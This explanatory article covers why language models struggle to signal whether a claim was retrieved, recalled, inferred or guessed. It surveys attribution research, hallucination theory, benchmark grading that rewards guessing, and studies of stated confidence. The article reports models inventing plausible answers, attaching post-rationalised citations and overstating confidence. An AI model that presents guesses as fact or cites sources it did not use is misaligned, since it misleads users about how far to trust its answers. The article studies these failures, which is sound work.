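# Why language models struggle to signal whether a claim is retrieved, inferred or generated

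## What it means for a claim to be retrieved, inferred or generated

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the likely next piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise files and draft legal or medical documents. When a model states a fact, it may have copied it from a document it was given, reproduced it from training, worked it out from other facts, or filled a gap with something plausible. The sentence reads the same in every case. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the sentence or where to check it, but so far models signal it poorly.

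### How a model writes a sentence

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, models use tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, the model computes $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a long answer. If it picks "all" first, the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77.

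How the program picks is a separate matter from what the model predicts. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture compares three rules on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and yields "the capital of France". Pure sampling draws from the whole distribution, unlikely tokens included, and the lecture's example of the result is "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability, here 90%, and yields "known for its stunning architecture". A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts the odds before the draw. Each token $w$ has a raw score $s(w)$, and

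$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A low sampling temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a high one spreads it across more tokens. A date in an answer can therefore depend on a random draw, and a person who asks the same model twice may get two different years.

The probabilities depend on the context and the weights. The context is text that includes the question, any instructions, any documents or search results, and the model's answer so far. The weights are numbers inside the network that the model learns in training and that stay fixed while it answers. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a smaller set of numbers called biases) and learned from over 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 37 per parameter.

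Most of what a model's weights hold comes from pretraining, in which a training program runs the network over a very large corpus and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin list examples of what a model can learn from this next-token objective: who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that "he" is a likely word after "the professor said that". Training stores the author's name, the arithmetic and the social stereotype in the same weights, without labeling any of them.

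Developers then post-train the model with instruction tuning, on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some test. Post-training could in principle teach a model to keep track of where its claims come from, but only if the reward depends partly on doing so. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examines search agents trained to produce verifiably correct answers, and notes that no term in the training objectives concerns whether the passage cited for a sentence is the one that produced it.

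### Four origins for one sentence

Mechanically, a model generates everything it writes, including word-for-word quotations. The labels "generated" and "retrieved" are therefore informative only if they refer to something other than the mechanism. They can usefully refer to a claim's origin, meaning whatever determined its content.

A claim is *retrieved* if the model took it from a document or tool result in its input. It is *recalled* if the model reproduced it from knowledge stored in its weights during training, which researchers often call parametric memory. It is *inferred* if it follows from retrieved or recalled facts in one or more steps. It is *generated without basis* if the model produced it because it was plausible, without a supplied fact, stored fact or valid derivation to support it. The term "hallucination" does not map consistently onto these categories, because some researchers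 use it for plausible statements that are false and others for plausible statements that lack support, including guesses that happen to be right.

In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model replies, "The bridge opened in 1932." Here are four ways the model could have produced that reply.

| Origin | What lay behind "1932" | What would change the year |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | A council leaflet in the input gives the opening as 1932 | Editing the leaflet to read 1934 |
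| Recalled | The input has no date, but local histories in the training corpus gave 1932 | Training on histories with another date |
| Inferred | The input puts the start of work in 1928 and the opening four years later | Editing 1928 to 1930 |
| Generated without basis | Neither the input nor the training corpus gives a date, and 1932 is a likely sort of year for such a bridge | No edit to a fact about this bridge; perhaps a reworded question or a fresh random draw |

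The four replies are identical, so even a close reading can't distinguish them. The cases differ in what the model would have written under other circumstances, shown in the right-hand column, and a user can't see that from a single reply.

### Where the borders blur

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Suppose the training corpus never gave the bridge's opening date but did contain a passing remark about the town's building boom between the wars and a caption to a 1935 photograph of traffic on the bridge. The weights may then hold something like "late 1920s or early 1930s", and 1932 is a plausible pick from that range. If the model's vocabulary splits the year into "19" and "32", the model may have remembered the first token and guessed the second. A little more text about the bridge would narrow the range to two years, and a little more would narrow it to one, but there is no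 point at which the model stops guessing and starts remembering.

Jurafsky and Martin's explanation of question answering illustrates this shading. Given the question "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training data included many texts about Darwin and many questions followed by answers. The data need not have included that exact question, since the model can generalise from other questions about authorship. It learns both a general pattern, in which a question about an author is followed by a person's name, and a specific link between this book and Darwin. Where the specific link is weak, the general pattern still leads the model to produce a name.

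Recall and inference overlap as well. A model that completes "the square root of 4 is" may be repeating a string it has seen thousands of times or doing something closer to a calculation, and the output "2" doesn't show which. Mixed cases are also common. If, according to the leaflet, the bridge opened in the same year as the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the model has to retrieve that premise, recall when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and infer that the answer is 1932.

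The model's own words also become part of its context. Suppose it has guessed that the bridge dates from 1932, and the user asks how old the bridge will be in 2026. The model subtracts correctly and answers 94. But an inferred claim has to start from retrieved or recalled facts, and this one starts from a guess, so 94 has no more basis than 1932 had. The guessed year now appears in the conversation as if someone had supplied it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn that a conversational system that cannot tell its own output from the user's will treat its mistakes as facts the user provided.

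Origin has to be judged claim by claim, because one sentence may contain several claims. In "The steel bridge, which opened in 1932, carries the main road", a model could take the steel from a leaflet it was given, take the road from the user's question and make up the year. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by marking the start and end of the text that needs a source. Even then, the marked text may be too short to state the full claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a citation attached to the single word "tallest", where the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

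### Truth, confidence, support and use

People who ask whether an answer is "grounded" may want to know whether the claim is true, how sure the model is, whether some source supports the claim, or whether the claim came from that source. The answer to one of these questions is often a poor guide to the others.

Whether a claim about the bridge is true depends on the bridge, not on where the claim came from, so a baseless guess can be right and a faithful copy can be wrong if the leaflet has a misprint. Wallat and colleagues similarly point out that a false answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is false.

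A model's confidence can be measured from its probabilities or from what it writes about its own confidence, and the two may differ. Researchers call a model calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at a probability of 0.8 are right. Calibration is valuable, but it does not show where a claim came from. A date in a leaflet and a date from a thousand training documents can both get a probability near 1, and so can a popular misconception. Token probabilities can also be a misleading measure of belief, because a model may split its probability between "opened in 1932" and "opened in the spring of 1932" without any doubt about the year.

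People confuse support and use more often than any other pair. Worledge and colleagues call them corroborative and contributive attribution. A source corroborates a claim if it contains the same words, a fair paraphrase, or something from which the claim follows. The same sources would support the claim whichever model wrote it. Contribution is specific to a model, and the test for it is counterfactual. A source contributed if the content of the claim would have been different had the model trained without that source. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A training document contributed if removing it would change the reply to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the reply would become "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content.

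Worledge and colleagues restrict contribution to training data. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to text in the model's input and adds a case in which the two kinds of attribution come apart completely. Suppose the leaflet reads "work began in 1932 and the bridge opened in 1936", and the model, misreading it, gives 1932 as the opening. A search for support finds nothing, because nothing in the input supports the claim. A search for causes finds the leaflet, which is what someone trying to repair the error needs. (The misreading also fits none of the four origins well. The year did come from a document, but the claim did not.)

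The reverse case, in which a source supports a claim but the model didn't use it, is harder to notice. It arises in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document containing that statement. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer in its weights and then matched it to a document that agreed. The output is the same either way. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if, in addition, the document was in the retrieved set and had a causal effect on the statement. A citation attached to an answer the model produced some other way is post-rationalised. If the model matches on the word "Berlin" alone, it may even cite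 a document about the city's nightlife, which would make the citation incorrect as well.

Even when a source supports a claim, it can matter whether the system used that source. This seems to matter little for a single sentence that a reader has checked against the source, but more where checking is hard. Wallat and colleagues have in mind legal and medical documents, which can be too complex for a simple comparison. Use also matters when facts change. If someone replaces the leaflet with a corrected one, a system that was reading it will correct its answer, while a system that was answering from memory may repeat the old answer and cite the new leaflet.

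Even in principle, it is difficult to establish that a model used a particular source, because a claim can have more than one sufficient cause. If the leaflet is removed, a model that also remembers the date will still write 1932, but the leaflet may still have contributed to the original answer. Similarly, if the model learned the date from ten local histories, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, though together they are the whole reason for the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that such overlap is common in RAG because the collections that systems search often include texts the model trained on. They also caution that a model's earlier exposure to a document makes recall possible but does not show that recall took place. Use is therefore hardest to prove for well-known facts, because so many sources support them.

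### How people keep track of sources

Human memory poses a similar problem. Lindsay (1994) explains in *Memory Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Testimony* that an eyewitness has to separate memories of the event from memories of other information about it, which psychologists call source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued in *Source Monitoring* that people judge a memory's source from the qualities of the remembered experience, using flexible criteria that are open to error. The meta-analysis *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises the theory as holding that memories carry no label of their source and that people rely on cues such as sensory detail, the surrounding circumstances and traces of their own mental effort.

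Some languages mark the result of that judgement in their grammar. Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, calls this evidentiality and gives an example from Nheêngatú, a lingua franca of north-west Amazonia. Someone who saw a man leave says *u-sú u-piniatika*, "he went fishing", while his aunt, who only heard about it, adds *paá*, roughly "they say". The recurring meanings in such languages are sight, the other senses, inference from visible results, assumption from reasoning, report, and report from a named source.

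English has optional phrases for marking where a claim came from, and a language model can write "according to the leaflet" as easily as it writes 1932. But the model generates that phrase the same way it generates the year, as tokens that are probable at that point in the text. Whether the phrase matches the real origin of the year depends on whether something in training made it match.

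## What the training objective rewards, in theory

Models first learn to write phrases like "according to the leaflet" during pretraining. The pretraining objective depends only on how probable the model makes the text in its corpus, so nothing in it ties such phrases to where a claim came from. Theorists have shown, under simplifying assumptions, that a model which fits its corpus well will make some things up even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

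### A loss with no term for origin

For a training text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \hat p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability for the token that came next. The average of this quantity over the corpus is the cross-entropy, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.105 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.693, and one at 1 adds nothing.

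Suppose a training document says that the bridge opened in 1932. One network might give the year a probability of 0.9 because an earlier paragraph of the same document mentions it. A second might ignore that paragraph and reach 0.9 from what its weights hold about the town, and a third might add four years to the date when work began. All three have a loss of 0.105 on the year. The weights affect the loss only through the probabilities, so two computations that give every text in the corpus the same probability have exactly the same loss. (Training changes the weights in small steps, and some computations are easier to reach that way than others. It may therefore settle on one mechanism, but the preference comes from the network's design and the search procedure, not from the objective.)

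The training loss treats phrases about sources like any other text. The corpus contains "I read that", "I remember" and "by my calculation" because people read, remembered and calculated things. A model that learns to predict these phrases learns when people write them, which may not be when the phrases are true of the model.

This argument rests on the form of the loss rather than on experiments, and there is a good reply to it. The loss has no term for grammar either, yet models learn grammar because it helps them predict text. They could learn to track truth and source for the same reason. News reports often repeat a statement and then discuss it, so a network that tracks what appeared earlier in a document will predict the rest better. Careful writers mostly get their facts right, so a network whose weights hold the right facts will also predict their sentences better. Pretraining may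 well produce internal signals that distinguish information in the context from information in the weights.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. The training objective does not require a model to turn those signals into accurate statements about itself. The corpus also has few examples of models doing this, because most such statements in it are people describing their own reading and memory. Experiments are needed to show how much models learn to do it anyway.

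### Why fitting a true corpus still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* whether a model trained only on true text would still hallucinate, by which they mean produce plausible falsehoods. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

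They open the preprint by asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

It isn't obvious that a model trained on an error-free corpus must make errors. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites a random document from the corpus. But both are bad at the pretraining task, which is to match the probabilities of text in general. The proof therefore has to connect errors to how well a model matches those probabilities.

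The connection runs through a yes-or-no problem that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal V$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal E$. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution $p$, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can take this test if someone applies a simple rule to its probabilities and labels a text valid when $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of items this rule gets wrong, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model, when it writes freely, produces an error. Then

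$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. If the rule labels a false text valid, the model generates that text with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, while the text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

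The other kind of mistake is a valid text that falls below the threshold. Valid texts make up half the test, so the total probability of texts below the threshold under the training distribution is twice the rate of these mistakes. The model's total for the same texts must be within $\delta$ of that. The model gives each valid text below the threshold a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so their combined probability is at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold must be on false texts.

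An invented case with one person and 365 possible birthdays shows how tight the bound can be. The training distribution contains only the true date, but the model's sample missed it, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. It classifies all the incorrect dates correctly but misclassifies the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 0.5$. No date lies above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

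Models can also fail the test for reasons other than statistical gaps. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The rule for counting letters is simple, but the model received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. In the terms used here, V3 failed at inference, not because it lacked a fact.

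### Why cross-entropy favours calibration

The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is usually small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. They consider multiplying the model's probability for each text above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude exactly $\delta$. If those texts hold 70% of the model's probability but only 60% of the training distribution's, $\delta$ is 0.1, and shifting some probability away from them lowers the loss. Once training reaches a local minimum, no such improvement remains, provided the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

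This is calibration in a weak and slightly unusual sense. Ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, whereas $\delta$ compares the model's output with the corpus at a single threshold. A model that has learned nothing can still have a $\delta$ of zero if it gives every text the same probability.

Suppose that 60% of the training texts about people's birthdays give the date and 40% say "I don't know". For a person absent from the training data, a calibrated model will say "I don't know" 40% of the time and guess a date the other 60%, matching the mix it saw. A model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong date, but its miscalibration $\delta$ is 0.6, and its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives real dates a probability of zero. So cleaning the corpus and adding abstentions does not remove the pressure to guess, because the model learns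 how often people abstain rather than learning to abstain when it lacks the fact.

The best-known evidence on calibration, now mostly of historical interest, is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It plots the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy, before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, since reinforcement learning replaces cross-entropy with another objective. But the plots cover one model and one kind of question, with only the letters A to D as plausible answers, so they can't show whether the model had learned to abstain after reinforcement learning.

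Even perfect plots would have left origin open, since a calibrated 90% may rest on memory or on inference.

### Facts that appear once

The Is-It-Valid bound is abstract because nobody can list every error. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024) ties the same pressure to something one could in principle count in a corpus. It builds on an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If an angler catches 100 fish, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the estimated chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is 20/100.

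Kalai and Vempala applied this to statements. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) lists the assumptions: each document makes one true statement, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and once the corpus is fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a rate at least about equal to the share of training statements that appear only once, called the monofact or singleton rate.

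Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to questions and to "I don't know" answers. In their version each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other, so no pattern can help. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm satisfies

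$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays there are always 364 wrong answers, so $2/m$ is 2/364, or about 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound depends heavily on the size of the sample.

| Training examples, $N$ | $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ | Lower bound on the error rate |
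|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.903 | None (the formula gives −0.71 − δ) |
| $10^6$ | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| $10^8$ | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ |

The theorem gives no information with ten thousand examples and starts to give some only at around 330,000. This is mainly because the constants in the proof are loose, rather than because of anything about small corpora. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound has a sampling term of only about 0.06 at $N = 10^4$ and the same 99% confidence, although it requires false statements to outnumber true ones by far more than 364 to 1.

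Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most $\mathrm{sr} - \mathrm{sr}/365 + 13/\sqrt N$, which is 20.1% for $10^8$ examples. So the lowest guaranteed error rate for a calibrated model in this setting is between 18% and about 20%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* says informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts it gets wrong need not be the ones that appear once. The algorithm behind the upper bound, described in the paper's supplement, memorises every birthday in its sample, including those it saw once, so all its errors concern people the sample missed. The share of facts that appear once only indicates how often a questioner is likely to ask about those people.

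The supplement also explains why no algorithm could do better. If a person's birthday is arbitrary and absent from the training sample, the trained model would be the same whatever the date was, so the date might as well be drawn at random after training. On average, any rule for separating the right date from the wrong ones will then fail on half of the test's weight for that person, the same as flipping a coin.

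For a person in its sample, this idealised learner puts all the probability it gives to dates on the recalled one. For anyone else, it spreads the same total evenly over 365 dates. At least in this simple world, someone who could see those probabilities, or who asked several times, could tell recall from guessing. A single text answer would not be enough, because recalled and guessed dates have the same format. The probabilities would be much less help in telling a recalled date from an inferred one when both have a probability near 1.

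Language models rarely get national capitals wrong. This is what one would expect from the theorem, because capitals appear many times in any large corpus and so have a singleton rate near zero. Miao and Kearns (2026) varied how much of the training set was novel in simulations, and Uzunoglu and colleagues report that hallucination rose and fell as Kalai and Vempala predicted. Kalai and colleagues say the agreement "largely" holds.

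The singleton argument fits references to books and articles less well. Authors, publishers and databases repeat these references many times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This is consistent with a lower bound, since a model can always do worse, but it means that counting singletons misses one of the most familiar kinds of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than a database would.

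### New statements, true and false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if calibration leads to errors, giving it up is not enough to avoid them. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, every training statement is true, so a model that produces falsehoods must be innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse holds with high probability, so a model that innovates will also hallucinate. A calibrated model innovates when a large share of true statements is missing from its training data, but an uncalibrated model that goes beyond its training data has the same problem.

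A larger corpus does not solve hallucination either. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually becomes vacuous, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would remove hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend instead on the innovation rate and do not weaken as the corpus grows.

This framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the corpus could produce, and a hallucination as any other statement. In Das and Srivastava's example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Even a valid deduction would count as a hallucination if no Wikipedia editor had written it down.

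The argument depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes inference almost by definition. If the leaflet says that work began in 1928 and took four years, then "the bridge opened in 1932" is far more likely to be true than "the bridge opened in 1951", even if neither sentence appears anywhere. The assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala distinguish these from systematic facts, which follow from rules. Uzunoglu and colleagues give the example 2.345754 < 8.754, which a model can get right without having seen it.

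Uzunoglu and colleagues relax the assumption to allow for scientific discoveries, which are also true statements absent from the training data. They note that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for such discoveries under any learning algorithm. In their version, some unseen statements form a frontier of candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the corpus. The expected ratio of true to false statements among the frontier statements a model produces is then between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. For example, the model makes an average of one discovery per falsehood if every candidate has a 0.5 probability of being true, and nine per falsehood if that probability is 0.9.

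In experiments with models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, training sets with more monofacts led to more discoveries. So the same tendency to go beyond the corpus produces both invented birthdays and useful conjectures. A sound inference has stronger support in the corpus than a guess does, but neither the training objective nor the text of the answer records how strong that support is.

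### Whether errors are inevitable

A different argument concludes that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. It draws on computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, and its usual source is Xu and colleagues (2024). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates it in two main steps.

The first step uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all the possible inputs $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, then defines a "true" answer function that disagrees with model 0 on input 0, with model 1 on input 1, and so on, so that every model is wrong about at least one input. The second step uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program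 can solve it in every case. A model that answers yes or no to every such question must be wrong infinitely often, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, a table of corrections would be enough to solve the problem.

These proofs are correct but have little bearing on ordinary claims. In the first, the mathematician defines the truth to differ from the models' answers, whereas the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on what any model outputs. This proof also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, because it too differs from the defined truth. The second requires the model to answer yes or no every time. Neither proof gives an error rate, and a single failure on an input that no one will ever type is enough to satisfy the first theorem. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can avoid error on an undecidable question by refusing to answer, though it is then incomplete.

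Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a limited assistant with a large $\delta$. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The statistical theorems apply to models that imitate a corpus. Post-training can move models away from imitation, so the harder question is why they still abstain so rarely afterwards.

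### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with only a 1-in-365 chance of getting a birthday right therefore has a higher expected score if it names a date than if it abstains, so the best policy under this rule is never to abstain.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that appear on influential leaderboards or have their own. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which another model rates responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair answer that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could well score below a partly invented answer.

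Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

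Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of the question. The instructions would state a confidence threshold $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points if it answers. This is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays exactly when confidence exceeds the stated threshold. Here is how it works out for a model that is 60% confident.

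| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

This was tested in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The first test used a simple method for reducing hallucination, with no stated scoring rule. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. A developer choosing between systems on accuracy alone would have rejected the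 method.

When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the consistency check improved scores at every nonzero penalty they tried. Scores also improved at zero penalty, but abstaining is pointless there, so they used a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Without the check, all four models guessed too often at penalties of 3 and 9, even though they were told the penalty. They scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

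The mathematics of grading is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain that grading explains why released models guess. The proof concerns an ideal test-taker that maximises its expected score. Applying it to real models depends on the claim that developers select data, methods and models by their benchmark results. That claim is plausible, but the experiment changed the wording of prompts and did not train any model under a new scoring rule. Other researchers have since trained models with rewards for calibration. As Kalai and colleagues concede, users also rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions, so a model that abstains well when the prompt states the stakes may still have to estimate them in ordinary use.

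Even when a model can search documents, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess if the search finds nothing useful. A better grading rule would remove the incentive to guess, but it would not give the model an incentive to report where a claim came from. If the rule makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, a model that is 90% sure a bridge opened in 1932 should answer, and it earns the same point whether it read the year, remembered it or worked it out. To reward a true account of where the year came from, a developer would have to grade that account separately, which would require knowing the origin independently of what the model writes.

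## Experiments that ask models how sure they are and where an answer came from

Researchers who control a model's input can know independently where an answer came from, so they can ask the model about the origin and check its reply. Most studies, though, have asked models how likely an answer is to be right, which is easier to check because it requires only an answer key.

### Stated confidence

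Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured the confidence of Anthropic's models in two ways. In the first, a model answered a question, and the researchers then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. Answers with a probability above 0.5 were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall.

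They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". To get training data, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864, meaning that a question it could answer scored higher than one it could not about 86% of the time. On school maths problems, the AUROC fell to 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. The models and figures are now mainly of historical interest.

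Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so newer tests usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way in a preregistered study. On average, the models stated 88% confidence, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and underconfident on easier science trivia and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern. A simple explanation is that stated confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it stays too high when questions get harder and too low when they get easier.

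To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked the models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also estimated the chance that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and US life tables gave the true chance. For the one-year margin, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all margins, the average estimate was 53.5% for the five reasoning models, which their developers market as working through intermediate steps, and the true figure was 54.2%. For the six chat models, the average estimate was 66.5% and the true figure was 52.8%.

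For a test of 15 models, some of them newer, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who picks at random among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of

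$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The Brier score rewards knowing more answers as well as being calibrated. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16.

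A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. The better models typically stated 25% confidence on these, which in this narrow setting comes close to admitting that an answer has no basis. But the models' guesses were right far more than 25% of the time, so the wrong options may have been less plausible than the right ones.

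Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters is near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

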